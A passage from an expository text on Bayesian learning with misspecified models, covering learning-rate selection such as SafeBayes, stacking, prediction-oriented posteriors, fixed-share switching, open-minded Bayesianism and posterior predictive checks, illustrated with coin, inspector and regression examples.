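If w(h) is the posterior weight of hypothesis h and x is the new observation, the two losses are:

- Loss of the averaged forecast: −ln Σ w(h) P(x | h)
- Expected loss of a random hypothesis: Σ w(h) [−ln P(x | h)]

The expected loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior is never smaller than the loss of the averaged forecast. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. The difference between the two losses is the *mixability gap*. When the coin agent has even odds on 1/3 and 2/3, a random hypothesis has an expected loss of 0.752 on the next flip and the averaged forecast has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.059. At odds of 1,000 to 1, the gap is below 0.001. It is zero only if all the hypotheses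 with any weight give the observation the same probability, so a large gap means that the posterior is still spread over hypotheses that give it different probabilities.

A posterior can look concentrated at almost every moment and still have a large total gap. If one of the coin agent's hypotheses were true, the expected total would level off at about 0.7. With a fair coin, the odds keep returning to even, and each return adds to the total, which averages about 8 after 1,000 flips and 17 after 4,000. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, for countable classes under some conditions, that an agent who trusts its model and prior expects the gap per observation to shrink roughly as (ln n)/n. A large total is therefore evidence of misspecification. But a lower η can't help the agent with the fair coin, because both hypotheses have the same expected loss at every learning rate.

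In the regression problem a lower η does help. A randomly drawn hypothesis belongs to the class, so its expected log loss can't be lower than that of the best hypothesis, and SafeBayes gives no credit for a good mixture of bad hypotheses. For each η, its total is the sum of two parts:

- **Tempered forecast loss.** This is the sum of −(1/η) ln Σ w(h) P(x | h)^η over the observations. It exceeds the total loss of any hypothesis h by at most −(1/η) ln π(h), where π(h) is the prior. This is the ordinary bound on log loss when η is 1, and it becomes weaker as η falls.
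- **Remaining gap.** This is the extra loss from having to forecast with single hypotheses. It can be large when η is near 1, and becomes negligible if η is small enough.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, the remaining gap rose sharply at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes set η close to 0.4 on most runs.

This is the *randomised* version. The *in-model* version replaces the random draw with one hypothesis, whose parameters are the posterior averages. In a linear regression with a fixed noise level, the in-model version picks the η with the smallest total squared error on successive predictions. The randomised version also penalises a posterior that is still spread out.

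### Results on the regression data

In the main experiment, SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. To reach the same squared error, it needed only about twice as many observations as in the control experiment, where the model was correct. A good method could hardly do better, since half of the points are identical and carry little information. Both versions of SafeBayes soon settled on the model with four covariates, and using 100 candidate covariates instead of 50 made little difference.

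In ridge regression, the in-model version predicted slightly better than the randomised version but overestimated its own errors. The randomised version's error estimates were more accurate. A randomised variant that fixed the noise level in advance did worst of the four versions Grünwald and van Ommen tried, and sometimes did worse than ordinary Bayes.

Cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, also chose η well when it scored predictions by squared error, but did terribly when it used log loss. An analyst who only wants a low squared error may therefore not need SafeBayes.

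When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes at averaging over models. It did better in ridge regression, but only because the prior was too wide. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and lost a little accuracy. SafeBayes also takes much more computation than ordinary Bayes, since 100 observations and 25 learning rates require 2,500 posteriors.

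The theory behind SafeBayes doesn't cover these experiments. As Grünwald and van Ommen summarise it, Grünwald's 2012 theorem assumes that the prior puts enough probability near the best hypothesis and that the probabilities any two hypotheses give the same observation never differ by more than a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, the posterior with the chosen η, averaged over all sample sizes so far, concentrates on the best hypothesis with probability 1. In several settings, with a suitable prior, it does so as fast as any method can. But two normal distributions with different means violate the second assumption, and few people would average their posteriors. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the result holds without either the fixed factor or the averaging. In their experiments, averaging made SafeBayes's results smoother but not consistently better.

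### Methods that aim at something else

Other methods of setting η have different aims. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes three of them alongside SafeBayes.

Holmes and Walker choose η so that a real observation changes the tempered agent's beliefs, on average, as much as it would change an ordinary Bayesian's if the best hypothesis were true. They measure this change, the information gained, by comparing the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior.

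Lyddon, Holmes and Walker use a bootstrap, repeatedly giving the observations random weights and refitting the model to measure how much the estimate varies. They choose η so that the posterior contains as much information about the parameters as the bootstrap distribution does. With one parameter, η = V/J, where V and J are the quantities in the sandwich variance.

Syring and Martin tune η directly for coverage. They draw many new samples from the observed data with replacement, compute a credible region from each, and count how many regions contain the original estimate. They lower η if fewer than 95 per cent do and raise it if more do.

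These aims can lead to very different answers. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the true standard deviation is 2, but the model assumes a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In a large sample, the results are approximately as follows.

| Method | η | Coverage of the 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 67% |
| SafeBayes | 1 | 67% |
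| Holmes and Walker | 0.63 | 78% |
| Lyddon and co-authors | 0.25 | 95% |
| Syring and Martin | 0.25 | 95% |

SafeBayes leaves the learning rate η at 1 because the posterior is already centred on the right value. Lowering η would widen the posterior, so a hypothesis drawn at random from it would predict worse.

The bootstrap method of Lyddon and co-authors can go wrong when there are several parameters. In the earlier example of two independent means, with real standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 instead of the assumed 1, it gives η = 2.1, which reduces the coverage of the first interval from 67 to 50 per cent. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses the same matrices V and J. One version divides the number of parameters by the trace of JV⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). In the same example, this gives η = 0.47, which raises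 the first interval's coverage from 67 to 85 per cent but widens the second interval, which was already too wide. Onizuka also notes that Syring and Martin's η depends on the chosen coverage level, so an analyst who wants both 80 and 95 per cent intervals may get two different posteriors.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting of a normal model with the wrong variance. When the error was mild, all four methods had coverage close to the 95 per cent target. As the error grew, coverage fell well below the target for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method, but stayed at the target for the other two.

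They then tested a linear regression with four coefficients and 100, 200 or 400 observations. The model assumed constant noise, but the real noise depended on the first covariate. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 when that covariate was in its top 5 per cent. Over the middle 90 per cent, the standard deviation was 0.5 in the mildest case and 0.1 in the most severe. All four methods did well in the mildest case, with learning rates near 1. In the more severe cases, only Syring and Martin's method reached 95 per cent, and some of the others fell far short with 100 observations. The methods differed much less when the noise was constant but had heavy tails.

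Wu and Martin used logistic regression to estimate how much a patient's measurement must improve before the patient feels better. When the real relationship was far from logistic, all four methods had poor coverage. Even when the mismatch was mildest, coverage fell as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Wu and Martin then replaced the likelihood with the share of patients that a threshold misclassifies. With this loss, Syring and Martin's method reached 95 per cent coverage at every sample size, but SafeBayes set η too high and its intervals were too narrow.

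This comparison judged methods mainly by coverage, which favoured the method designed for coverage that Martin had helped to develop. Wu and Martin acknowledge that this method has no formal proof, and they did not test forecasts.

### A check that cannot see the learning rate

In a *posterior predictive check*, analysts simulate new data from a fitted model and check whether the real data look unusual in comparison. Zafar and Nicholls suggested in 2024 using the smallest η that passes such a check, and reported promising results with a model of how word meanings change. They used the log likelihood of the data to measure how unusual the data were.

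Le proved that this method cannot identify η in some of the simplest models. In a linear regression with normal noise of known variance and a flat prior, the tempered posterior has the same centre for every η, so the real data always get the same score. The noise in the simulated data, measured from the hypothesis that produced them, also has the same distribution for every η. The check therefore either accepts every learning rate or rejects them all. It rejects them all when the real noise is much larger than the model assumes, which is when tempering would help.

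If the variance is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, the result of the check depends only on the sample size, the number of coefficients and η, not on the observed values. The method then usually returns the smallest η on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, this was 0.1, and the 90 per cent forecast intervals contained 97 to 99 per cent of new observations. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes. The proof doesn't apply to models with strongly informative priors or noise that isn't normal, so it doesn't contradict Zafar and Nicholls's results.

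### Learning η from held-out data

Lee and colleagues show that an agent can have a posterior for η if it sets some data aside. The agent computes the tempered posterior for each η from the training data, then updates a prior for η according to how well each tempered posterior predicts the held-out data. To estimate parameters, they score the joint probability of the held-out observations, which favours a posterior that gives high density to the best parameter value. For forecasting, they score each held-out observation separately.

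The best η under the joint score depends on the particular sample. Suppose the agent estimates a normal mean from 100 training observations, with an assumed variance of 1, a flat prior and unlimited held-out data. The best η is then 1/(100e²), where e is the error of the estimate. An error of 0.2 gives an η of 0.25, and an error of 0.1 gives an η of 1.

Ray and colleagues studied how the chosen η behaves as the sample grows. They simulated regressions in which the model left out a covariate. The omission raised the noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model still assumed 1.

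| Method | Behaviour of η with the wrong model |
|---|---|
| SafeBayes | approaches a constant |
| Cross-validation with squared error | approaches a constant |
| Cross-validation with log loss | shrinks roughly as 1/n |
| Single split into training and test data, with squared error | effectively infinite about half the time, otherwise shrinks roughly as n^−0.6 |

Log loss leads to such a small η because only a very wide posterior can give the forecasts enough variance. The posterior then never narrows, however much data arrive. With the single split, the posterior collapses to a single point about half the time, leaving no uncertainty. Otherwise, η shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is too fast for the posterior mean to behave like the usual estimate. Ray and colleagues' theorems describe the posterior in these cases, but do not show that the chosen η gives correct coverage. On wage data for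 28,155 American men, SafeBayes almost always chose values near 1, even when the model left out relevant variables.

For some models of counts and other discrete data, an analyst can avoid choosing η. In *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026) score each parameter value by how unevenly one would have to weight the observations to make that value the best fit. More uneven weights give a lower score, and this score replaces the likelihood. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples even if the model is wrong, under smoothness conditions and with a fixed number of parameters. The intervals are for the parameter value that fits best by a measure other than KL divergence.

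### Whether the right η should depend on the task

A strict Bayesian would object to choosing η to suit the task. In the standard theory, an agent uses one posterior for every decision, and only the payoffs change. An agent that updates with η = 1 to compress a data set and η = 0.4 to predict averages from it seems to hold two sets of beliefs about the same facts.

Grünwald and van Ommen accept that the learning rate depends on the task, but reply that using one posterior for every purpose makes sense only if the agent thinks its model is right in every respect. Someone who knows the model is wrong may still have good reason to trust it for some purposes. They challenge strict Bayesians to explain why Bayesian methods so often succeed with models their users know to be false, and critics who would abandon Bayesian methods in such cases to come up with something better.

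They also agree that a badly wrong model often needs replacing. They recommend a lower learning rate when the class already contains a hypothesis that is good enough for the task but ordinary updating may fail to find it. If the hypothesis with the lowest log loss is poor for the task, they advise changing the model or the loss.

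## Mixing wrong models instead of choosing one

Bayesian averaging mixes hypotheses only because the agent doesn't yet know which one is right. As evidence comes in, nearly all the weight usually moves to a single hypothesis. If every hypothesis is wrong, this can make forecasts worse, because a mixture that permanently keeps weight on several hypotheses may predict better than any of them alone.

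If the coin agent gave equal weight to its hypotheses of 1/3 and 2/3 on every flip, it would always forecast 1/2, which is exactly right for a fair coin. With a weight of w on the 2/3 hypothesis, the forecast is (1 + w)/3, so a weight of 0.8 is right for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, however, the weight swings between the two hypotheses for the fair coin and settles on 2/3 for the other coin, because the agent believes that one hypothesis governs every flip. Keeping a lasting mixture means treating each flip as if one of the two hypotheses had been picked afresh.

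### Stacking

*Stacking* chooses the weights that give the mixture the lowest loss on held-out data. Statisticians first used it in the 1990s to combine point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. With log loss, it works as follows:

1. For each model k and each observation xᵢ, fit the model to all the other observations and record the probability pₖ(xᵢ) that it gives to xᵢ.
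2. Choose weights wₖ that are not negative, sum to 1 and minimise −Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ pₖ(xᵢ).
3. Fit each model to all the data and forecast with the weighted average.

Holding out each observation stops a flexible model from gaining weight by memorising the data. Bayesian weights depend only on each model's prior and total loss, whereas stacking can also give a model weight for predicting observations that the others predict poorly.

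The coin agent's hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so stacking picks the weight that would have best forecast the flips so far. After 510 heads in 1,000 flips, it gives the 2/3 hypothesis a weight of 0.53 and forecasts heads with probability 0.51. Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis odds of about a million to one and forecasts heads with probability 0.667.

Yao and colleagues compared stacking with Bayesian averaging on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their eight candidate models had the same standard deviation, and their means were the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the model with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08. The best mixture puts about 62 per cent on that model and 38 per cent on the one with mean 4, which lowers the divergence to about 0.011. Over 500 simulations, stacking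 had a lower average log loss than Bayesian averaging except in very small samples.

Adding copies of the model with mean 4 also made Bayesian averaging worse, since each copy received its own share of prior probability, but it didn't affect stacking. Vague priors cause a similar problem. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, widening its prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the model's forecasts but divides the model's posterior probability by about 100.

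Stacking can overfit its weights. It has a 34 per cent chance of putting all the weight on one hypothesis after ten flips of a fair coin, and about a one in a thousand chance after 100 flips. Yao and colleagues also found the weights unstable in small samples, and suggest giving the weights a prior when there are many models.

A mixture also can't add the effects of different models together. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, the outcome depended on the sum of 15 effects, and each candidate model included only one. Stacking predicted better than the six alternatives, but no weighting of one-effect models can reproduce the sum. If an analyst can build a larger model that includes the candidates, Yao and colleagues prefer that to stacking.

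Log loss may also be the wrong score for the task. In Grünwald and Langford's example of three classifiers, stacking by log loss would choose the equal mixture, which gets more labels wrong than any single classifier.

### Posteriors built for prediction

Stacking weights a short list of models, but the same idea works for a continuous range of parameter values. The ordinary posterior minimises the expected log loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis plus the KL divergence from the prior. A *prediction-oriented posterior* replaces the first part with the log loss of the averaged forecast. For weights q(h) and a prior π(h), it minimises

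−Σᵢ ln Σₕ q(h) P(xᵢ | h) + Σₕ q(h) ln[q(h) / π(h)]

Whereas SafeBayes looks for hypotheses that predict well individually, a prediction-oriented posterior rewards hypotheses that predict well together.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) allows any proper scoring rule in place of log loss and adds a learning rate. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) searches within a flexible family of distributions and can penalise departures from the ordinary posterior instead of the prior. *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for scientific models made of differential equations. Its score, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much simulated data differ from real data and gives little weight to extreme outliers.

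In large samples, the prediction-oriented posterior collapses to a point if no mixture predicts better than the best single hypothesis. Otherwise it stays spread out. Either could happen to the coin agent.

| Real share of heads | Long-run weight on the 2/3 hypothesis | Long-run forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.667 (correct) |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.667 (wrong, but the best available) |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.600 (correct) |
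| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.500 (correct) |

Lai and colleagues give an example of a normal model with an unknown mean and a standard deviation fixed at 1. If the real standard deviation is also 1, their posterior for the mean collapses to a point. If it is 2, the posterior keeps a standard deviation of √3 however much data arrive. The forecast then has the right variance, because the model's variance of 1 and the posterior's variance of 3 add up to the real variance of 4. Mixing can only widen the model's forecasts, so if the real standard deviation were 0.5, the posterior would collapse and the forecasts would remain too wide.

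McLatchie and colleagues prove that, for independent data and under technical conditions, these posteriors eventually forecast better than ordinary ones whenever mixing helps. If some mixture matches the truth exactly, the forecasts converge on it and become calibrated. Otherwise an error remains, and the forecasts are generally not calibrated.

### Tests on scientific data

McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, a few of which had much higher redshifts than the rest. The ordinary posterior's widest forecast intervals contained too few of the actual redshifts. The prediction-oriented posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss on held-out data.

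The method also did well on a physics model known to be approximate. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) modelled how neutrons scatter off calcium nuclei. The ordinary posterior's 68 per cent interval contained only half of the measurements. The prediction-oriented posterior also agreed better with the range that physicists accept for a parameter describing how sharp the edge of the nucleus is.

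Shen and colleagues tested predictions of how a drug would change signalling inside a cell. They simulated data from a model whose reaction rates varied over time, then fitted a version with constant rates. The ordinary posterior put almost all its probability on a wrong prediction, while their posterior gave a much wider range. The wider range matters here because the treatment was absent from the training data, and the theorems about forecasting more data from the same source don't cover such a prediction.

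These posteriors have been very hard to compute because they have no explicit formula. The 2026 paper approximates them by sampling groups of m hypotheses and scoring each group's equally weighted average forecast. With log loss, this amounts to a tempered posterior over groups, so standard sampling methods work. On crime data from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, groups of 16 already predicted held-out regions significantly better than the ordinary posterior. With groups of 256, a general-purpose sampler took about four hours, but a specialised one took two minutes.

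An agent that learns continuously can't generally compute its next prediction-oriented posterior from just the current one and the new observation, as it could with Bayes' rule, so it has to go back to the earlier data.

### What the spread means

A posterior that stays spread out no longer expresses uncertainty about one fixed quantity. With 10,000 observations and a real standard deviation of 2, the sample mean is usually within 0.04 of the true mean, but the 95 per cent posterior interval in Lai and colleagues' normal example would still be about plus or minus 3.4. That interval describes how much the mean would have to vary between observations to explain the data.

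The same is true of the thermometer that shows 999 in one reading out of a hundred. If the prior allows such values, a prediction-oriented posterior based on log loss will put about 99 per cent of its weight near 20 degrees and 1 per cent near 999. This mixture describes the readings much better than a single normal distribution centred on 29.8, but it doesn't mean there is a 1 per cent chance that the room is at 999 degrees.

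Sometimes the parameter does vary. Lai and colleagues simulated microscope images of a protein that can be open to different degrees, and their posterior recovered the distribution of openings, while the ordinary posterior concentrated on a single value. They also analysed voter turnout among 68,643 Americans in 2000, using a model in which income had the same effect in every state. Their posterior was unusually wide for Alaska and Kentucky, and when they let the effect vary by state, these two states did have different slopes.

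In other cases the spread comes from a wrong formula. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers to predict success from distance. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest could reflect two groups of golfers. But when Lai and colleagues used a model based on the geometry of the shot, it fitted the same data well and their posterior concentrated on one set of parameters. The wrong curve therefore seems to explain the two peaks better than two groups of golfers would. Lai and colleagues recommend treating a wide posterior as a sign that the model needs changing, though they warn that more than one posterior may give the same forecasts. For example, if both the mean and the noise level of a normal model can vary, either can account for the extra variation.

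### The cost when one hypothesis is true

Methods that fit a mixture learn more slowly when no mixture is needed. Suppose one hypothesis is true and the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. After 100 flips, the Bayesian agent's odds for that hypothesis are typically around ten billion to one. Stacking still gives the false hypothesis some weight about half the time, typically around 10 per cent, because a mixture fits better when slightly fewer than two-thirds of the flips are heads. The resulting forecast error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips.

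McLatchie and colleagues prove that when the model is correct, prediction-oriented posteriors can do worse than ordinary ones by at most order (ln n)/√n.

### Forecasters that switch

Stacking assumes that the best weights stay the same, but sometimes one hypothesis predicts best for a while and then another does. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *fixed share* method, published in 1998, handles this by adding a step to Bayes' rule. After each observation, the agent:

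1. Updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which gives each hypothesis h a weight v(h).
2. Takes a fraction α of each weight and divides it equally among the other hypotheses.

With N hypotheses, the new weight of h is

(1 − α) v(h) + α [1 − v(h)] / (N − 1)

If the coin agent uses α = 0.1, no weight can rise above 0.9. Three tails in a row are enough for the other hypothesis to overtake the 2/3 hypothesis, however long the 2/3 hypothesis has been ahead. An ordinary Bayesian with odds of a million to one in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis would need about 20 tails in a row. With α = 1/2, the two weights return to 1/2 after every flip, so the agent always forecasts the fair coin correctly.

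Fixed share is equivalent to Bayesian updating on a larger set of hypotheses, each of which is a schedule stating which original hypothesis to use for each observation. A schedule that covers n observations and switches m times has a prior probability of

(1/N) × [α / (N − 1)]^m × (1 − α)^(n − 1 − m)

By the usual bound on log loss, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the schedule by at most minus the logarithm of this number:

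ln N + m ln[(N − 1)/α] + (n − 1 − m) ln[1/(1 − α)]

The first 780 flips of Jeffrey's coin consist of four runs, each longer than the last. The best schedule for the coin agent switches between 2/3 and 1/3 three times and has a total loss of 316. If α is 3/779, the bound adds about 20, so the agent loses at most 337, while ordinary updating loses 407.

The agent must choose α without knowing how often the best hypothesis will change. If α stays at 0.1 and the 2/3 hypothesis is true, the forecast never rises above 0.633, so the agent keeps losing at least 0.0024 more per flip, on average, than the true hypothesis.

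The *switch distribution* avoids this permanent penalty by using a prior over schedules with finitely many switches. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, designed it for models that are still learning. A simple model often predicts better at first because it has fewer parameters to learn, and a complex one overtakes it later.

They illustrated this by predicting each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, either from the previous character or from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total log loss (in base 2) was 40,000 bits lower. The complex model then predicted better, but Bayesian averaging kept predicting like the simple one until their total losses were equal, at about 310,000 characters. The switch distribution changed to the complex model almost as soon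 as that model began to predict better.

The same bound explains why switching adds so little loss. Even if the prior gave the best schedule a probability of one in a trillion, the agent would lose at most 40 bits more than that schedule. By character 310,000, Bayesian averaging had lost about 40,000 bits more.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, their method identifies the true model if it is on the list, and predicts as well as the best methods when the list contains only a series of increasingly close approximations. Statisticians had seen a conflict between these two aims, because each standard criterion achieved only one of them. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes the conflict as "almost" solved for a finite number of models, since the method's predictions can still converge more slowly than the best possible by a factor of order ln ln n.

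## Adding hypotheses the agent had not thought of

Tempering and mixing can only make better use of the hypotheses an agent already has. If all of these fit the data badly, the obvious remedy is a better hypothesis. A person watching Jeffrey's coin, with its ever longer runs of heads and tails, would soon guess that each flip tends to repeat the last. But Bayes' rule has no step for adding this hypothesis. It can't raise a probability of 0, and a hypothesis the agent had never thought of has no prior probability at all.

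Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is careful and each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection, or that it is careless and the chance is 20 per cent. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 0.00032 (0.2⁵) if the kitchen is careless and one in ten billion if it is careful. If she started with even odds, she should now give odds of more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and would come out positive on any dish.

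The five results she already has seem to make this belief reasonable. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining why. Once an agent has conditioned on some evidence, conditioning on it again changes nothing, so *old evidence* apparently can't support a new theory. Yet scientists often treat it as support. General relativity, for example, gained credibility by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

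### The catch-all

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that an agent should add a *catch-all* to its list, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The agent can then split new hypotheses off from the catch-all, which John Earman called "shaving off". For example, when doctors discover a new disease, they can list it separately as a possible cause of a patient's symptoms instead of including it under "some other cause" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Inductive Logic*). If the catch-all has a prior of 1/2, the agent can give a new hypothesis 1/4 and keep 1/4 for later ideas, without changing the priors of the old hypotheses.

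But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under the catch-all, and "something else is true" doesn't determine that probability. For the inspector, "something else" includes contaminated strips, which make five positive results certain, and strips that never react, which make them impossible. The missing probability is part of the denominator in Bayes' rule, so it affects the posterior probability of every hypothesis, though not the odds between the explicit ones. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if the agent could calculate this probability, its effect on the posterior would generally be large.

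One way around this is to give the catch-all the same score for every observation. The scores for the possible outcomes don't have to add up to 1, so the catch-all is not an ordinary hypothesis, but the agent can still multiply the scores together as if they were likelihoods. If the catch-all overtakes the other hypotheses, the agent knows that it needs new hypotheses.

The score is hard to choose. Over the first 780 flips of Jeffrey's coin, an agent that considers every bias has a log loss of about 0.455 per flip. With a score of 1/2, the catch-all has a loss of 0.693 per flip, so it falls far behind and the agent sees no reason to doubt its hypotheses. A score of 0.65 would put the catch-all ahead by a factor of about 150 million. But if the coin were fair and the agent had the right hypothesis, the same score would put the catch-all ahead of that hypothesis by a factor of 250 billion after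 100 flips. The score is a guess about how predictable the data are, and log loss alone can't show whether a better hypothesis exists or the data are just noisy.

### Open-minded Bayesians

Wenmackers and Romeijn call an agent that makes room for new hypotheses an *open-minded Bayesian*. When the agent adds a hypothesis, it keeps the odds between its old ones unchanged. It can set the new hypothesis's weight in several ways.

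In the *vocal* version, the agent writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown number τ and the probability of the data under the catch-all as another unknown. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it takes that hypothesis's prior out of τ and updates it on all the data so far. The unknowns remain in every posterior probability, so the agent can calculate only the odds between explicit hypotheses.

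In the *silent* version, the agent leaves out the catch-all and treats its probabilities as conditional on the truth being among the current hypotheses, which it can suppose without believing. The agent gives a new hypothesis whatever posterior probability p it likes and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − p. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this gives the agent so much freedom that the old evidence may not matter at all.

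They therefore recommend a *hybrid*. The agent stays silent until a new hypothesis arrives, then gives it part of the catch-all's prior and updates on the old data. Suppose the inspector started with 1/4 on each kind of kitchen and 1/2 on the catch-all, and now moves 1/4 from the catch-all to contaminated strips. Her three explicit hypotheses then have equal priors. The five positive results, which she had before she thought of contaminated strips, favour that hypothesis over a careless kitchen by 1 to 0.00032, or 3,125 to 1.

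Earman feared that repeatedly shaving probability off the catch-all would leave later theories with priors too small to compete. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if the catch-all's prior has no definite value. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, answer that an indefinite prior may not limit how much probability new theories receive, and that the real danger is giving them too much.

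### Newcomers that keep overtaking the truth

Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded agent still converges on the truth once someone has proposed it. Convergence here means that, with probability 1, the agent's forecast of the next observation approaches the true hypothesis's forecast. The agent converges if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but can fail to if they never stop.

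The silent version fails most easily. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the agent already has the right hypothesis. Occasionally, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next flip is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a posterior probability of 20 per cent. Each time, the agent gives tails a probability of at least 20 per cent when it should give 10 per cent.

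Making all the newcomers share a limited amount of prior probability may not make the hybrid safer, because a hypothesis that someone proposes after seeing the data can fit them perfectly. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent starts with a prior of 1/2 on the right hypothesis and 1/2 on the catch-all. Each newcomer takes half of the catch-all's remaining prior. It assigns probability 1 to the whole sequence of past flips, 0.9 to heads on the next flip, and 1/2 to heads on every later flip.

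The tenth newcomer has a prior of only 1/2,048. Suppose it arrives 20 flips after the ninth. Over those flips, the likelihood of every other hypothesis falls by a factor of more than 500,000, while the newcomer's is still 1. The posterior odds are therefore at least 280 to 1 in its favour, and the agent forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.9. If the gap between arrivals then grows by one flip each time, this pattern continues forever.

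Each of these bad forecasts has an expected extra log loss of 0.51, so the agent's regret grows without limit. The usual bound doesn't apply, because it requires every hypothesis to have contributed to the agent's forecasts from the start. There are more than a million possible sequences of 20 flips. If the agent had listed them all in advance, their average prior would have been below one in a million, small enough to cancel the advantage of a perfect fit. The hybrid agent instead gives a much larger prior to the one sequence it already knows occurred.

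### Giving newcomers no credit for old evidence

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a *forward-looking* agent as a repair. It also takes newcomers' priors from a catch-all, whose prior now has a definite value. But it sets a newcomer's probability for the past data equal to the probability the agent gave those data, which is the product of its past forecasts. The newcomer's starting weight among the explicit hypotheses is therefore just its prior, and only later data can change it. The idea comes from research on combining forecasters who are sometimes absent. In the fair-coin example, the tenth newcomer now starts with a weight of 1/2,047 and moves the agent's forecast only from 0.5 to 0.5002.

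They prove that once the true hypothesis has been proposed, the forward-looking agent's forecast of the next observation converges to the true hypothesis's forecast with probability 1. This holds even if the new hypotheses are designed to fit the past data, and regardless of how the agent divides the catch-all's prior among them.

The proof depends on how much weight the old hypotheses can lose. A newcomer with starting weight p multiplies their weights by 1 − p. If its arrival reduces the catch-all's prior from τ to τ′, this factor equals (1 − τ) / (1 − τ′). When one multiplies the factors for successive newcomers, the terms in between cancel, so the product never falls below 1 − τ, where τ is the catch-all's prior at the start. If a hypothesis h has weight w(h) at that point, the agent's total log loss from then on exceeds that of h by at most

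−ln w(h) − ln(1 − τ)

This bound holds for every sequence of data and doesn't require h to be true, so it also applies to an agent whose hypotheses are all false. In the fair-coin example, the agent's regret never exceeds 0.69, however many new hypotheses it adds.

The convergence theorem covers only forecasts of the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that it extends to forecasts of the whole future, but they have not proved it. The theorem also assumes that a fixed rule generates new hypotheses from the data. They acknowledge that this assumption fits poorly with the idea that nobody knows in advance what the agent will think of.

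The repair is also slow when the new idea is right. After five positive tests, a forward-looking inspector gives contaminated strips a probability of only 1/3. A sixth positive result raises this to 71 per cent, and it takes ten in all to reach 99.9 per cent. One defence of the delay is that the first five results led her to the hypothesis, so using them to support it would count them twice. But the rule also excludes earlier results when someone developed the theory without looking at them. Similarly, a trader who enters a market late earns nothing from bets that have already been settled.

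### Model checking

Gelman and Shalizi think good Bayesian practice needs a non-Bayesian step, which they call *model checking*, to discover a fault in the whole class of models. In this step, analysts compare the data with the implications they worked out from a model using Bayes' rule. If the two don't match, they revise the model.

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which Zafar and Nicholls also used to set the learning rate. It works as follows:

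1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
2. Calculate a statistic T that would reveal a particular kind of error.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as extreme as in the real data.

Suppose an analyst applies this to the first 780 flips of Jeffrey's coin, using a model that allows every bias but assumes the flips are independent.

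| Statistic | Real data | Average in simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 130 | 131 |
| Changes from heads to tails or back | 3 | 217 |

The number of heads is consistent with the model. But the simulated data would almost never have as few as three changes between heads and tails, so the model is clearly wrong, even if the analyst has no alternative in mind. The mismatch also suggests adding hypotheses in which each flip depends on the previous one.

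Gelman and Shalizi give an example from a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. The first model assumed that redrawing shifted the advantage of one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data showed this was wrong, because a party's earlier advantage predicted its later advantage much less well where the districts had been redrawn. Under the revised model, the main effect of redrawing was to reduce the advantage of whichever party had one. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach "falsificationist Bayesianism", because it relies on serious attempts to prove the model wrong.

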